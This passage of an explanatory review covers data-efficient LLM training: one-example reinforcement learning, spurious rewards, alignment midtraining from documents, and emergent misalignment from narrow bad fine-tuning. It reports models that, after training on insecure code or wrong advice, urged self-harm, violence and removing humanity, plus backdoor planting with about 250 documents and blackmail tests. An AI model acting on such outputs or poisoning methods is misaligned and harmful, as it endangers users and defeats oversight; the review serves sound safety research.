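The 2025 results are compatible with that finding. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on a random thousand examples scored about 17 points lower on the AIME than one trained on the whole pool, so the other 58,000 examples did help when the first thousand were chosen at random. Careful selection made up for most of the missing data, but it required the full pool and a way to judge which questions were difficult. The older experiments also used smaller models with less mathematical pretraining, and Ye and colleagues' test with Qwen1.5 suggests that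 such models learn much less from each example.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Fine-tuning on solutions requires a person or model to write them, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a problem and its final answer. The studies described below mostly used a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say eight. It chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ. A program reads the final answer in each attempt, usually from a box that the prompt asks for, and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 if not. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage,

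A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the attempt's own reward. If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. An update makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The changed model then writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

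If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A problem is therefore useful only if the model solves it on some attempts but not others.

Most versions add two safeguards. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability much further once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model helps preserve its general language ability. Many training programs also include an entropy term, which rewards the model for varying its choice of tokens.

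### One problem, two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to one problem at a time. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model that Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics. In one of the problems that worked best, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed, and the solver has to find the speed that produces a given pressure. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, so the stored answer of 12.8 is slightly wrong.

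Training on this problem raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on only one other problem, about a circle through three points, raised the score from 36.0% to 73.6% and the average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems, which included both, gave the same MATH500 score and an average of 35.9%.

Cutting the number of examples to one did not reduce the amount of training. In each step, Wang and colleagues filled a batch with 128 copies of the problem, had the model write eight attempts for each copy, and used these 1,024 attempts for eight updates. The circle problem gave its best average after 2,000 steps, or 16,000 updates from more than two million attempts. That is about 50 times as many updates as in the s1 experiment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training on one problem may take more computation than training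 on many.

The attempts differ because the model can do most of the sail problem but cannot reliably finish it. Out of 128 attempts before training, 57.8% ended in 12.7 or 12.70, 6.3% in 12.8 and 6.3% in 13, while others gave answers as far off as 4. If only 12.8 earns a reward, a group of eight attempts has about a 41% chance of containing at least one success, and so of providing a training signal in the first step.

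The model's test scores kept rising after step 100, even though it was by then solving the training problem almost every time, which should have stopped the learning. With the circle problem, the average score on the six tests rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the entropy term, which keeps the model's attempts varied enough to produce an occasional mistake. A single wrong attempt among seven right ones has an advantage of −2.65, so rare mistakes have a large effect. Without the entropy term, the scores improved little after step 150. In the last stage of training, the model's working on the sail problem became a jumble of languages that still contained the correct calculation, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

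Training on other single problems also worked. Wang and colleagues had ranked the 1,209 problems by how much the model's success on each varied during an earlier training run, and problems from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking all produced gains. Most of those they tried raised the MATH500 score by around 30 points or more. The two clear exceptions were a problem with a wrong stored answer, which raised the score by 18 points, and one so hard that the model almost never earned a reward, which raised it by 9.

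Wang and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its scores on the same tests they report, which makes all the results look somewhat better than they would on new tests. They did the same for the 1,209-problem runs, so the comparison between one problem and many is still fair.

### How much of the gain is format

A model can lose marks by failing to present its answer in the required format. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B put an answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. To measure how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues trained the model on the sail problem with a reward for any readable final answer, right or wrong. This raised the MATH500 score to 65.4%, an increase 80% as large as the one from rewarding the correct answer. Across all six tests, the format reward produced about two thirds of the gain.

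They also had another language model check each response for a correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. It found one in 35.8% of responses before training and 74.6% near the end, almost the same as under the original scoring. The trained model was therefore reaching more correct answers, not just boxing ones it already had. "Format" here seems to include finishing the solution without getting stuck in a loop.

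The content of the problem also contributed. When Wang and colleagues replaced the sail problem with just its last step, finding the cube root of 2,048, the MATH500 score reached 65.4%, the same as with the format reward. They suggest that the full problem has enough steps for the model to try different lines of reasoning.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat putting worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Wang and colleagues made this comparison by prompting with the sail problem and a solution written by the model. The prompt alone gave the 1.5-billion-weight model 59.0% on MATH500, compared with 72.8% from training. It gave the 7-billion-weight model 75.4%, compared with 79.2%, so most of the larger model's gain was available without changing any weights.

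Answer format distorts scores more on tests outside mathematics. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared three base models with four models trained from them by ordinary RLVR on many mathematics problems. Standard scoring programs showed large gains on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science. When Lyu rescored the same responses with a program that accepted an answer in the box or in the text, 82% of the gain disappeared. The base models had mostly given their answers in ordinary sentences, which the standard programs missed. On MATH500 and school mathematics, the base and trained models nearly always used the box, so programs that read only the box made almost no such errors.

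Claims that training on a single mathematics problem improves results in other subjects need the same check. Wang and colleagues reported a rise from 30.2% to 33.4% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give about 25%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked better still. If part of these gains comes from a change in where the model writes its answer, the scores overstate how much reasoning transferred.

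### Rewards that carry no information

Wang and colleagues' own controls raised a more basic doubt. When they trained on the sail problem using only the entropy term, with no reward for any answer, the MATH500 score reached 63.4% after 20 steps. With a stored answer of 929,725, which the model never guessed, it reached 64.4%. With an answer of 4, which is wrong but which the model could learn to give, it reached only 57.0%.

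Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found something similar when training on a full set of problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and changed only the rule for giving rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH500 score by 29.1 points, rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1, and giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4. In the same comparison, training on a single problem with its correct answer, as Wang and colleagues had done, raised the score by 26.0 points, only 4.6 more than random rewards.

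*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping. Without it, the rewards should cancel out, since they favour good and bad attempts equally. Suppose clipping limits the increase in a token's probability to 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise only to 1, an increase of 11%, so it never reaches the limit. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Clipping therefore restricts increases for rare tokens more often than for common ones, and over many updates the model drifts towards whatever it already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, already tended to reason by writing computer code, which tends to go with correct answers.

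Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Alibaba's default prompt.

### Memorised tests and other model families

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes a test in which models received the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, and a Llama model did so for 3.8%. On a new set of problems that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as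 leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

The 2025 AIME took place after Alibaba had released these models, so it is a cleaner test. Training on the sail problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on it from 4.6% to 7.1%, and the 7-billion-weight version's from 6.7% to 10.8%. These gains are small, and training on all 1,209 problems brought the larger model to 14.6%, so one problem no longer matched the full set for that model. The models from the fine-tuning studies scored much higher on the same exam. Ye and colleagues' model reached 44.6%, and the version of s1 trained on R1's traces reached 50.0%, which a model could hardly achieve by remembering old questions.

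Results also depend on the family of model. The table gives Wang and colleagues' MATH500 scores for the sail problem.

| Model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, without the extra mathematics | 3.2% | 43.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8% | 45.8% | 43.2% |

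For Llama, one problem did as well as the full set only because neither helped much, and performance usually began to decline within 200 steps. In a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on long reasoning traces, one problem raised the average score across six tests from 37.4% to 44.3%, while the full set raised it to 49.1%. Additional problems seem to matter more once a model has learned to present and finish its solutions.

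Random rewards transfer even less well to other models. Llama and OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse in the experiments that *Checking the Checkers* reviews. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama or harmed it. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards improved Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle. Llama hardly ever writes code when solving these puzzles, so a habit of reasoning in code can't fully explain why such rewards help.

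*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that its researchers believe were absent from Qwen2.5-Math's training data. They concluded that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are and provides little information about which answers are right. This would fit the gains Wang and colleagues got from the entropy term alone. Other researchers argue that the clipping bias is too small to teach anything and that a model's initial strength determines whether random rewards help. As of October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models.

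## Teaching a behaviour by describing it instead of showing it

The experiments described so far trained models on the behaviour itself, by showing them good responses or rewarding the good responses they produced. A developer can instead train a model on text that describes the behaviour, as a rule or as a statement of what the model does, and then check whether the model acts on it. Suppose a library wants its chatbot to move any due date that falls on a Sunday to the following Tuesday. The staff could write either of these training items.

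| Form | Training item |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | The question "My loan ends on Sunday 7 June. When is the book due?" with the answer "Tuesday 9 June" |
| Description | A page of the staff handbook: "Our chatbot moves any due date that falls on a Sunday to the following Tuesday" |

Both methods are tested by having a reader ask about a new date, without the handbook in the prompt. The demonstration fits several rules, so the chatbot might learn to add two days to every due date, or to make everything due on a Tuesday. The staff would need more examples to rule these out. The description rules them out in one sentence, so teaching by description can take far fewer examples.

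But training on the handbook page only makes the words on the page more likely. The loss doesn't depend on working out a date correctly, so the chatbot may learn to recite the rule and still tell readers to come on Sunday.

### One piece of code against a hundred worked examples

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested precise descriptions written as computer code. They generated 1,000 short Python functions with invented names. One, Blaankle, doubles a number and returns the absolute value of the result. The test questions were word problems that named a function and gave an input but left out the code. Before training, the models answered none of these questions correctly.

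The main experiments used 100 functions for practice and another 100 for testing. For each practice function, the model trained on the code and on 30 worked examples with particular inputs. For each test function, it trained on the code alone. The researchers tried two orders of training:

- **Practice first** (they call it proactive): the model trains on the code and worked examples of the practice functions, then on the code of the test functions.
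- **Code first** (retroactive): the model trains on the code of all the functions, then on the worked examples of the practice functions.

Each stage ran for five epochs, so the model saw each instruction five times. When the practice stage came first, Qwen3-14B correctly answered 37% of the questions about the test functions. Either stage alone produced little or nothing. The model apparently had to learn how code relates to results before reading new code could change its behaviour.

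To compare instructions with examples, Cook and colleagues took models that had finished the practice stage and taught them a function either from its code or from up to 100 worked examples. For Qwen3-14B, the code worked about as well as 100 examples, or better, whether the model wrote out its working or answered directly, though direct answers were less accurate.

This exchange rate leaves out the practice, which took 3,000 worked examples and 100 pieces of code. If each new function then saves 99 examples, the total saved exceeds those 3,100 training items after 32 functions. This assumes that a model without the practice would also need 100 examples per function, which the comparison did not test because both sides had been through the practice. An average accuracy of 37% is far from reliable, so the result compares two ways of partly teaching a function.

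Another experiment supports the idea that a description helps by stating the general rule. The researchers invented three ciphers that shift letters by a chosen amount, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on demonstrations that mostly used a few shifts. The model did worse on other shifts. When it was trained on the ciphers' code instead, its accuracy depended much less on the shift, and it did best when trained on both.

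The method also worked outside programming. The researchers wrote 200 artificial grammars and trained models on example sentences for only half of them. After both stages, the models wrote valid sentences in the other half far more often than chance. Models that went through only one of the stages did about as well as if they had strung words together at random.

Performance depended heavily on the model and the form of the instruction. An 8-billion-weight Llama model given 100 practice functions did about as well as a 1-billion-weight one given 800. Plain-English descriptions of the functions worked less well than code, though the difference was smaller in larger models. The researchers also had to vary the prompts that introduced the code. When they combined all the data in one training stage, an 8-billion-weight Llama model needed many more copies of each instruction to approach the two-stage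 result.

When the model was trained on code first, supervised fine-tuning on the worked examples initially made it memorise them, and reinforcement learning generalised better. On real programming problems, where the models already did well, training on the code first was barely better than practice alone. In every case, putting the code in the prompt was more reliable than training on it.

### Three thousand documents about animals

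In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to use midtraining to install compassion, which nobody can write as a Python function. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict chosen documents. Their main comparison used an 8-billion-weight Llama model that Meta had already fine-tuned as an assistant.

The researchers had a Gemini model write the roughly 2,500 to 3,000 documents, including policy memos, research abstracts and news articles. Many cited invented findings that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. None of the documents told the reader to care about animals. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

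Their test, ANIMA, has 26 questions, such as how a city might relocate a colony of foxes from a park. Another AI model marks each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, for example whether the answer considers the animals' interests. The researchers ran the test 30 times on each model, then fine-tuned both models on ordinary examples unrelated to animals and tested them again.

| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
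|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead fell from 36 points to 6, and then to a difference too small to be statistically significant. Even the initial lead doesn't show that a description teaches more than a demonstration of the same length, because the documents gave the model 5.12 million tokens to learn from and the answers only 0.19 million.

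Some of the compassion remained after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. In a separate comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a control model on documents about urban density. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%. The equal scores in the earlier comparison show only that the documents no longer had an advantage over the answers, because both of those models had trained on material favourable to animals.

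The test partly measures general skill at answering questions, which may be why unrelated training raised the second model's score from 40.4% to 51.7%. The same kind of training raised a base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, although the training data contained little about animals.

In another experiment, documents that attributed compassion to AI assistants had a larger effect than documents that discussed animal welfare without mentioning AI.

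### From backdoors to values

Brazilek and Tidmarsh argue that small numbers of documents could also influence much larger models. They cite the finding by Souly and colleagues that, regardless of model size, about 250 documents can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They accept that teaching compassion may take more documents than planting a backdoor, but point out that compassion conflicts less with ordinary fine-tuning than producing gibberish does.

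The inference does not hold. A backdoor ties one rare phrase to one simple response, and ordinary training data rarely contains the phrase, so later training is unlikely to change the response. Compassion has no trigger phrase and has to affect answers about farming, research and city planning, which ordinary fine-tuning may also cover. The steep fall in the ANIMA score after 2,500 unrelated examples suggests that this difference matters. The study also used only one size of model, so it could not show that the number of documents stays constant as models grow.

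Other researchers have found that model size does matter. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained several models on documents about a set of invented rules. Fifty million tokens had no effect on the behaviour of a model with 4 billion weights, but a large effect on one with 12 billion.

Much larger collections of documents can also fail to instil a value. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model similar in size to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens. These were stories, articles and lectures about AIs that faced a choice and behaved well. A second copy trained on documents about AIs that behaved badly. Both copies then went through training in reasoning.

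On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies differed in the expected direction. They scored about the same on most tests of ordinary conversation. On tests where the model carried out tasks, neither differed on average from a model trained without such documents. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the result doesn't show how the documents would work alongside safety training.

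### Knowing a rule and acting on it

Baines and colleagues measured the gap between stating a rule and following it. Their documents described an invented world in which AI dispatchers follow a charter to assign crews to trading voyages. The charter gives priority to qualified crews with fewer voyages that year and never mentions cost. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of these documents. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest.

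When the two motives conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A control model not trained on the charter documents did so 37% of the time. The documents had therefore changed what the model learned from examples that fitted both motives.

The researchers next replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with cases in which the assistant broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. A developer who tested it only by asking questions would have missed the change, because it answered almost exactly like the model trained without those 164 examples. It did as well on a quiz about the charter, recited the rules as readily, and was about as likely to favour following rules over making a profit.

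About half of the charter documents contained worked cases, so even the original 90% did not come from description alone. With the 12-billion-parameter model, 50 million tokens of the usual documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%. The same amount of text without worked cases raised it to only 37%, which is about a third of the gain from the usual documents.

Fine-tuning can make a model follow a described rule less often, even when the training examples don't contradict the rule. Baines and colleagues also wrote documents about an imaginary version of Python, some with sample code. After training on them, GLM-4.5-Air applied four of the new rules in 75% of the problems that called for them. That figure fell to 50% after the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,024 examples, most of them programs that used other rules of the imaginary version but none of these four.

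In a reinforcement learning experiment with the trading crews, another model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew. The researchers could not tell whether it failed to recall some of the rules or recalled them but did not follow them. Most of their results come from a single training run per condition, so small differences may be due to chance. The fall from 90% to 13% is too large to dismiss as chance, and similar falls occurred in other models.

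Some of this gap would remain even if the model were given the rule during the task. *ICLWorld* (2026) tests agents this way on computer and robot tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered about 97% of multiple-choice questions about the rules correctly, but agents identified the rule and then failed to carry it out in 53% to 69% of cases. Following a rule through a long task is difficult, so a model that fails to act on a rule may still have learned something from training on its description.

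Descriptions have worked best alongside demonstrations that agree with them. Baines and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on documents explaining the principles it should follow. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour alone gave a misalignment score of 0.44, where lower is better. Training on the documents first reduced the score to 0.06. When the researchers reversed 2% of the examples, the scores rose to 0.65 without the documents and 0.31 with them, so the documents gave partial protection.

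Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports better results from descriptions than OpenAI's experiment did. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the principles Anthropic wants the model to follow, improved its behaviour on tests that looked nothing like the documents. So did training on fiction about AIs acting admirably. Training on prompts similar to those in a blackmail test reduced blackmail on that test but did not improve results on a broader assessment.

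## Broad misalignment from a few thousand narrow examples

Fine-tuning can also install behaviour that nobody intended and that none of the examples show. In their insecure-code experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers in which the fine-tuned model encouraged users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to someone short of money and favoured getting rid of humanity.

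Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, which here means broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow domain. It is an odd case for counting examples because the training data contained 6,000 examples of the narrow fault but none of the broad behaviour.

### Wrong answers in eight subjects

To test whether insecure code was a special case, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried eight other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025): health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each subject, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers had more technical detail and were harder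 to spot.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers, updating all the weights. One pass through 6,000 examples in batches of 64 takes about 94 updates. They then gave each model 44 questions that Betley and colleagues had written. Some invite an opinion, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, while others come from people who are bored, short of money or in danger. GPT-4o graded the replies. A reply counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical, so wanting more power was not enough.

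Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, while the correct answers produced none. The rates were broadly similar across the wrong sets, and all were higher than the rate for insecure code. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance started its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Ten of the 44 questions are about health, so the model trained on health advice was tested partly on its training subject, but that can't explain the results for cars or mathematics.

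Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The grading may partly explain this difference, because it excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and the models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of those.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the standard version, so fine-tuning was not simply removing the standard version's safety training.

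Another possibility is that the wrong answers were worded with some malice, since GPT-4o had been instructed to make them wrong. Reinforcement learning can test this because it gives the model no written answers to copy. The researchers trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 6,000 prompts in each of four subjects, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice or insecure code. Misalignment appeared in several subjects, though it took many more updates than fine-tuning did. It was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. When the standard model was trained on health advice, the run collapsed and the model never learned the task.

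Since scores carry so little information, these results suggest that training can easily produce broad misalignment. A possible reason appears in the models' written reasoning, where those rewarded for wrong answers sometimes described themselves as a "bad boy" or as one of the unrestricted characters that internet users ask chatbots to play.

### A character the model already knows

Wang and colleagues looked for the change inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activations into simpler components called features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, only 64 of which were active for any one token. They trained it on activations from the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining documents, because they guessed that the relevant concepts had formed in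 pretraining.

They ran the original model and the fine-tuned ones on the 44 questions and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen. They then used steering to find which of the 1,000 features that rose most controlled the behaviour. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. A feature was relevant if adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious and subtracting it made a misaligned model behave better. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

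The strongest of the ten features activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. In conversations, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), especially those that tell the model to play a character without scruples. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. A persona feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a type of character. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

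Among the models they examined, the rise in the toxic persona feature separated the misaligned from the aligned without error, but they had used many of the same models to find the feature, which weakens this evidence. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide more convincing evidence in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a replication on four other models whose weights anyone can download. Steering a single feature made Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Only about a fifth of the features they chose for testing could cause misalignment, but features picked at random from those that had shifted almost never did.

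Fine-tuning would amplify such a character if doing so made the training answers more likely. Wang and colleagues tested this by steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, without changing its weights. The loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on nearly every set of correct advice.

A toy calculation shows how large the benefit could be. Suppose a model answers as a helpful adviser 99% of the time and as a malicious one 1% of the time. The helpful adviser gives a particular piece of bad car advice with probability 0.01, and the malicious one with probability 0.5. The overall probability of the bad advice is

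0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.015,

which corresponds to a loss of about 6.1 bits. If training raises the malicious adviser's share to 50%, the probability becomes 0.255 and the loss falls to 2.0 bits. One adjustment to something the model already has saves about four bits on every example in the dataset, whichever part of the car the question is about.

A model could do just as well in training by learning to give bad advice only about cars. But it would then have to learn both to give bad advice and to limit it to cars, and a dataset containing only questions about cars gives it no reason to learn the limit. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches the broad solution more efficiently than the narrow one, and that the broad solution is more stable.

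### How much of the data has to be bad

Real datasets are more likely to contain a mix of good and bad answers than only bad ones. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion that were bad. They mixed insecure code with secure code and, separately, subtly wrong health advice with correct advice.

| | Wrong health advice | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona feature already higher | 300 (5%) | 300 (5%) |
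| Misaligned answers appear | 1,500 (25%) | 4,500 (75%) |

With 300 bad examples, an average batch of 64 would have contained about three, so nearly every update included some. The models still gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but the persona feature had clearly risen, and the researchers suggest monitoring it as an early warning. In the code mixtures, the models began writing insecure code at a slightly lower proportion of bad examples than the one at which they became malicious.

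The experiment can't show whether the number or the share of bad examples mattered, because the total was fixed and each added bad example replaced a good one. It also didn't establish 25% and 75% as minimums, because the researchers tested only certain proportions. They note that attackers have corrupted models in other ways with much smaller fractions of bad examples.

### Some bad examples matter more than others

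Some bad examples also contribute more to misalignment than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight OLMo model on 5,900 of the OpenAI team's wrong answers about careers, after which it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They then estimated each example's influence by comparing the change to the weights that would make that example more likely with the change that would make the model's misaligned answers more likely. The more the two changes point in the same direction, the higher the example's estimated influence.

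To check the estimates, they removed 20% of the examples (1,180) and retrained. Each result comes from 12 runs with different starting points and orderings.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Removing bad advice could therefore make the model worse. The least influential examples seem to have diluted the effect of the others, although training on enough of them alone also produced a misaligned model.

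A random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as all 5,900, even though one pass over them in batches of 16 takes only about 18 updates. Carefully selecting the 5% could produce a misalignment rate as high as 60% or as low as 20%.

One percent, or 59 examples, was not enough in a single pass. This may have more to do with the number of updates than the number of examples. Fifty-nine examples give only four updates, and the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten, so training would have ended before the rate reached its full value. When they repeated the data to match the number of updates in the full run, about 100 exposures per example, the most influential 59 produced most of the original misalignment. The least influential 59 still had hardly any effect.

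In one study, about 295 bad examples alone were enough for full-strength misalignment, while in the mixture experiment 300 bad examples among 5,700 good ones had no visible effect on behaviour. The models, subjects and training methods differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, it suggests that the good examples counteracted the bad ones, and that the share of bad examples matters here, unlike for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents.

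The traits that make an example influential are less clear. Paulo and colleagues found that influential answers tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but selecting examples by those traits, or with a standard program for detecting harmful content, worked less well than selecting them by estimated influence. The ranking of examples also depends on the model. Rankings from two runs of the same model agreed closely, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, whereas rankings from different models agreed only moderately for car advice and sometimes disagreed outright for careers and education. Filtering out the worst examples for one model may therefore do little for another.

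### Which models are affected

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less often in other models, although early reports had given the impression that almost any model would become misaligned. They trained 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a second copy of each on secure code. They tested the models by having them complete 240 unfinished sentences. For an opening about being betrayed by a trusted person, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about going after the person with a gun.

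A model counted as misaligned if its insecure copy scored significantly worse than its secure one. Only 2 of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned in both training runs, and three more were misaligned in one. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67 with GPT-4o included, using an outside estimate of its size. Most of that correlation comes from the models above 200 billion weights.

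Any size threshold that exists for insecure code does not hold for bad advice. When the same researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, every one became misaligned, although larger models were again more severely affected. Vetter and colleagues trained models of 7 to 27 billion weights on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned.

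Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size at all. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy, leaving out test questions from the same domain as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% gives a Δ of 0.5, because the behaviour has gone half of the way to its maximum.

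| Model | Billions of weights | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |

The largest model tested has 70 billion weights, so the study could not have detected a threshold at 200 billion. Its results do weigh against a steady increase with size among smaller models. The two newest models were the least affected, but this is weak evidence that recent models are immune. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the LoRA settings left much of the network that combines information across tokens unchanged. Ministral scored high, but it also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes. Each figure rests on a single training run per dataset.

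Studies may disagree partly because they use different tests. Averaged across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most researchers use, yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on the Δ scale. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

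### Whether stopping earlier avoids it

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment results from overtraining. They saved checkpoints while training models on insecure code and looked for the last one at which the model was not yet significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, models had learned 93% of the narrow task by then. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of it after eight updates of 128 examples each, or about 1,000 in total, and became broadly misaligned only as training continued. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have preserved at least 90% of the task, and in the other two it would have preserved 75% and 87%.

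The remedy did not work for medical advice. Misalignment appeared after the models had learned, on average, only about 39% of the task, and no run could keep 90% of the task and avoid misalignment. The researchers attribute this to the similarity of the two things being measured, since giving patients reckless advice is already behaviour that a test of harm and safety will detect.

Results from Zhang and colleagues are also evidence against a general cure. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell. They then trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would give equally low loss and better behaviour. None did to any meaningful extent. This suggests that for bad advice there may be no safe stopping point that still leaves the behaviour fully installed. It is compatible with the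 finding on code, where the task score levelled off while training continued.

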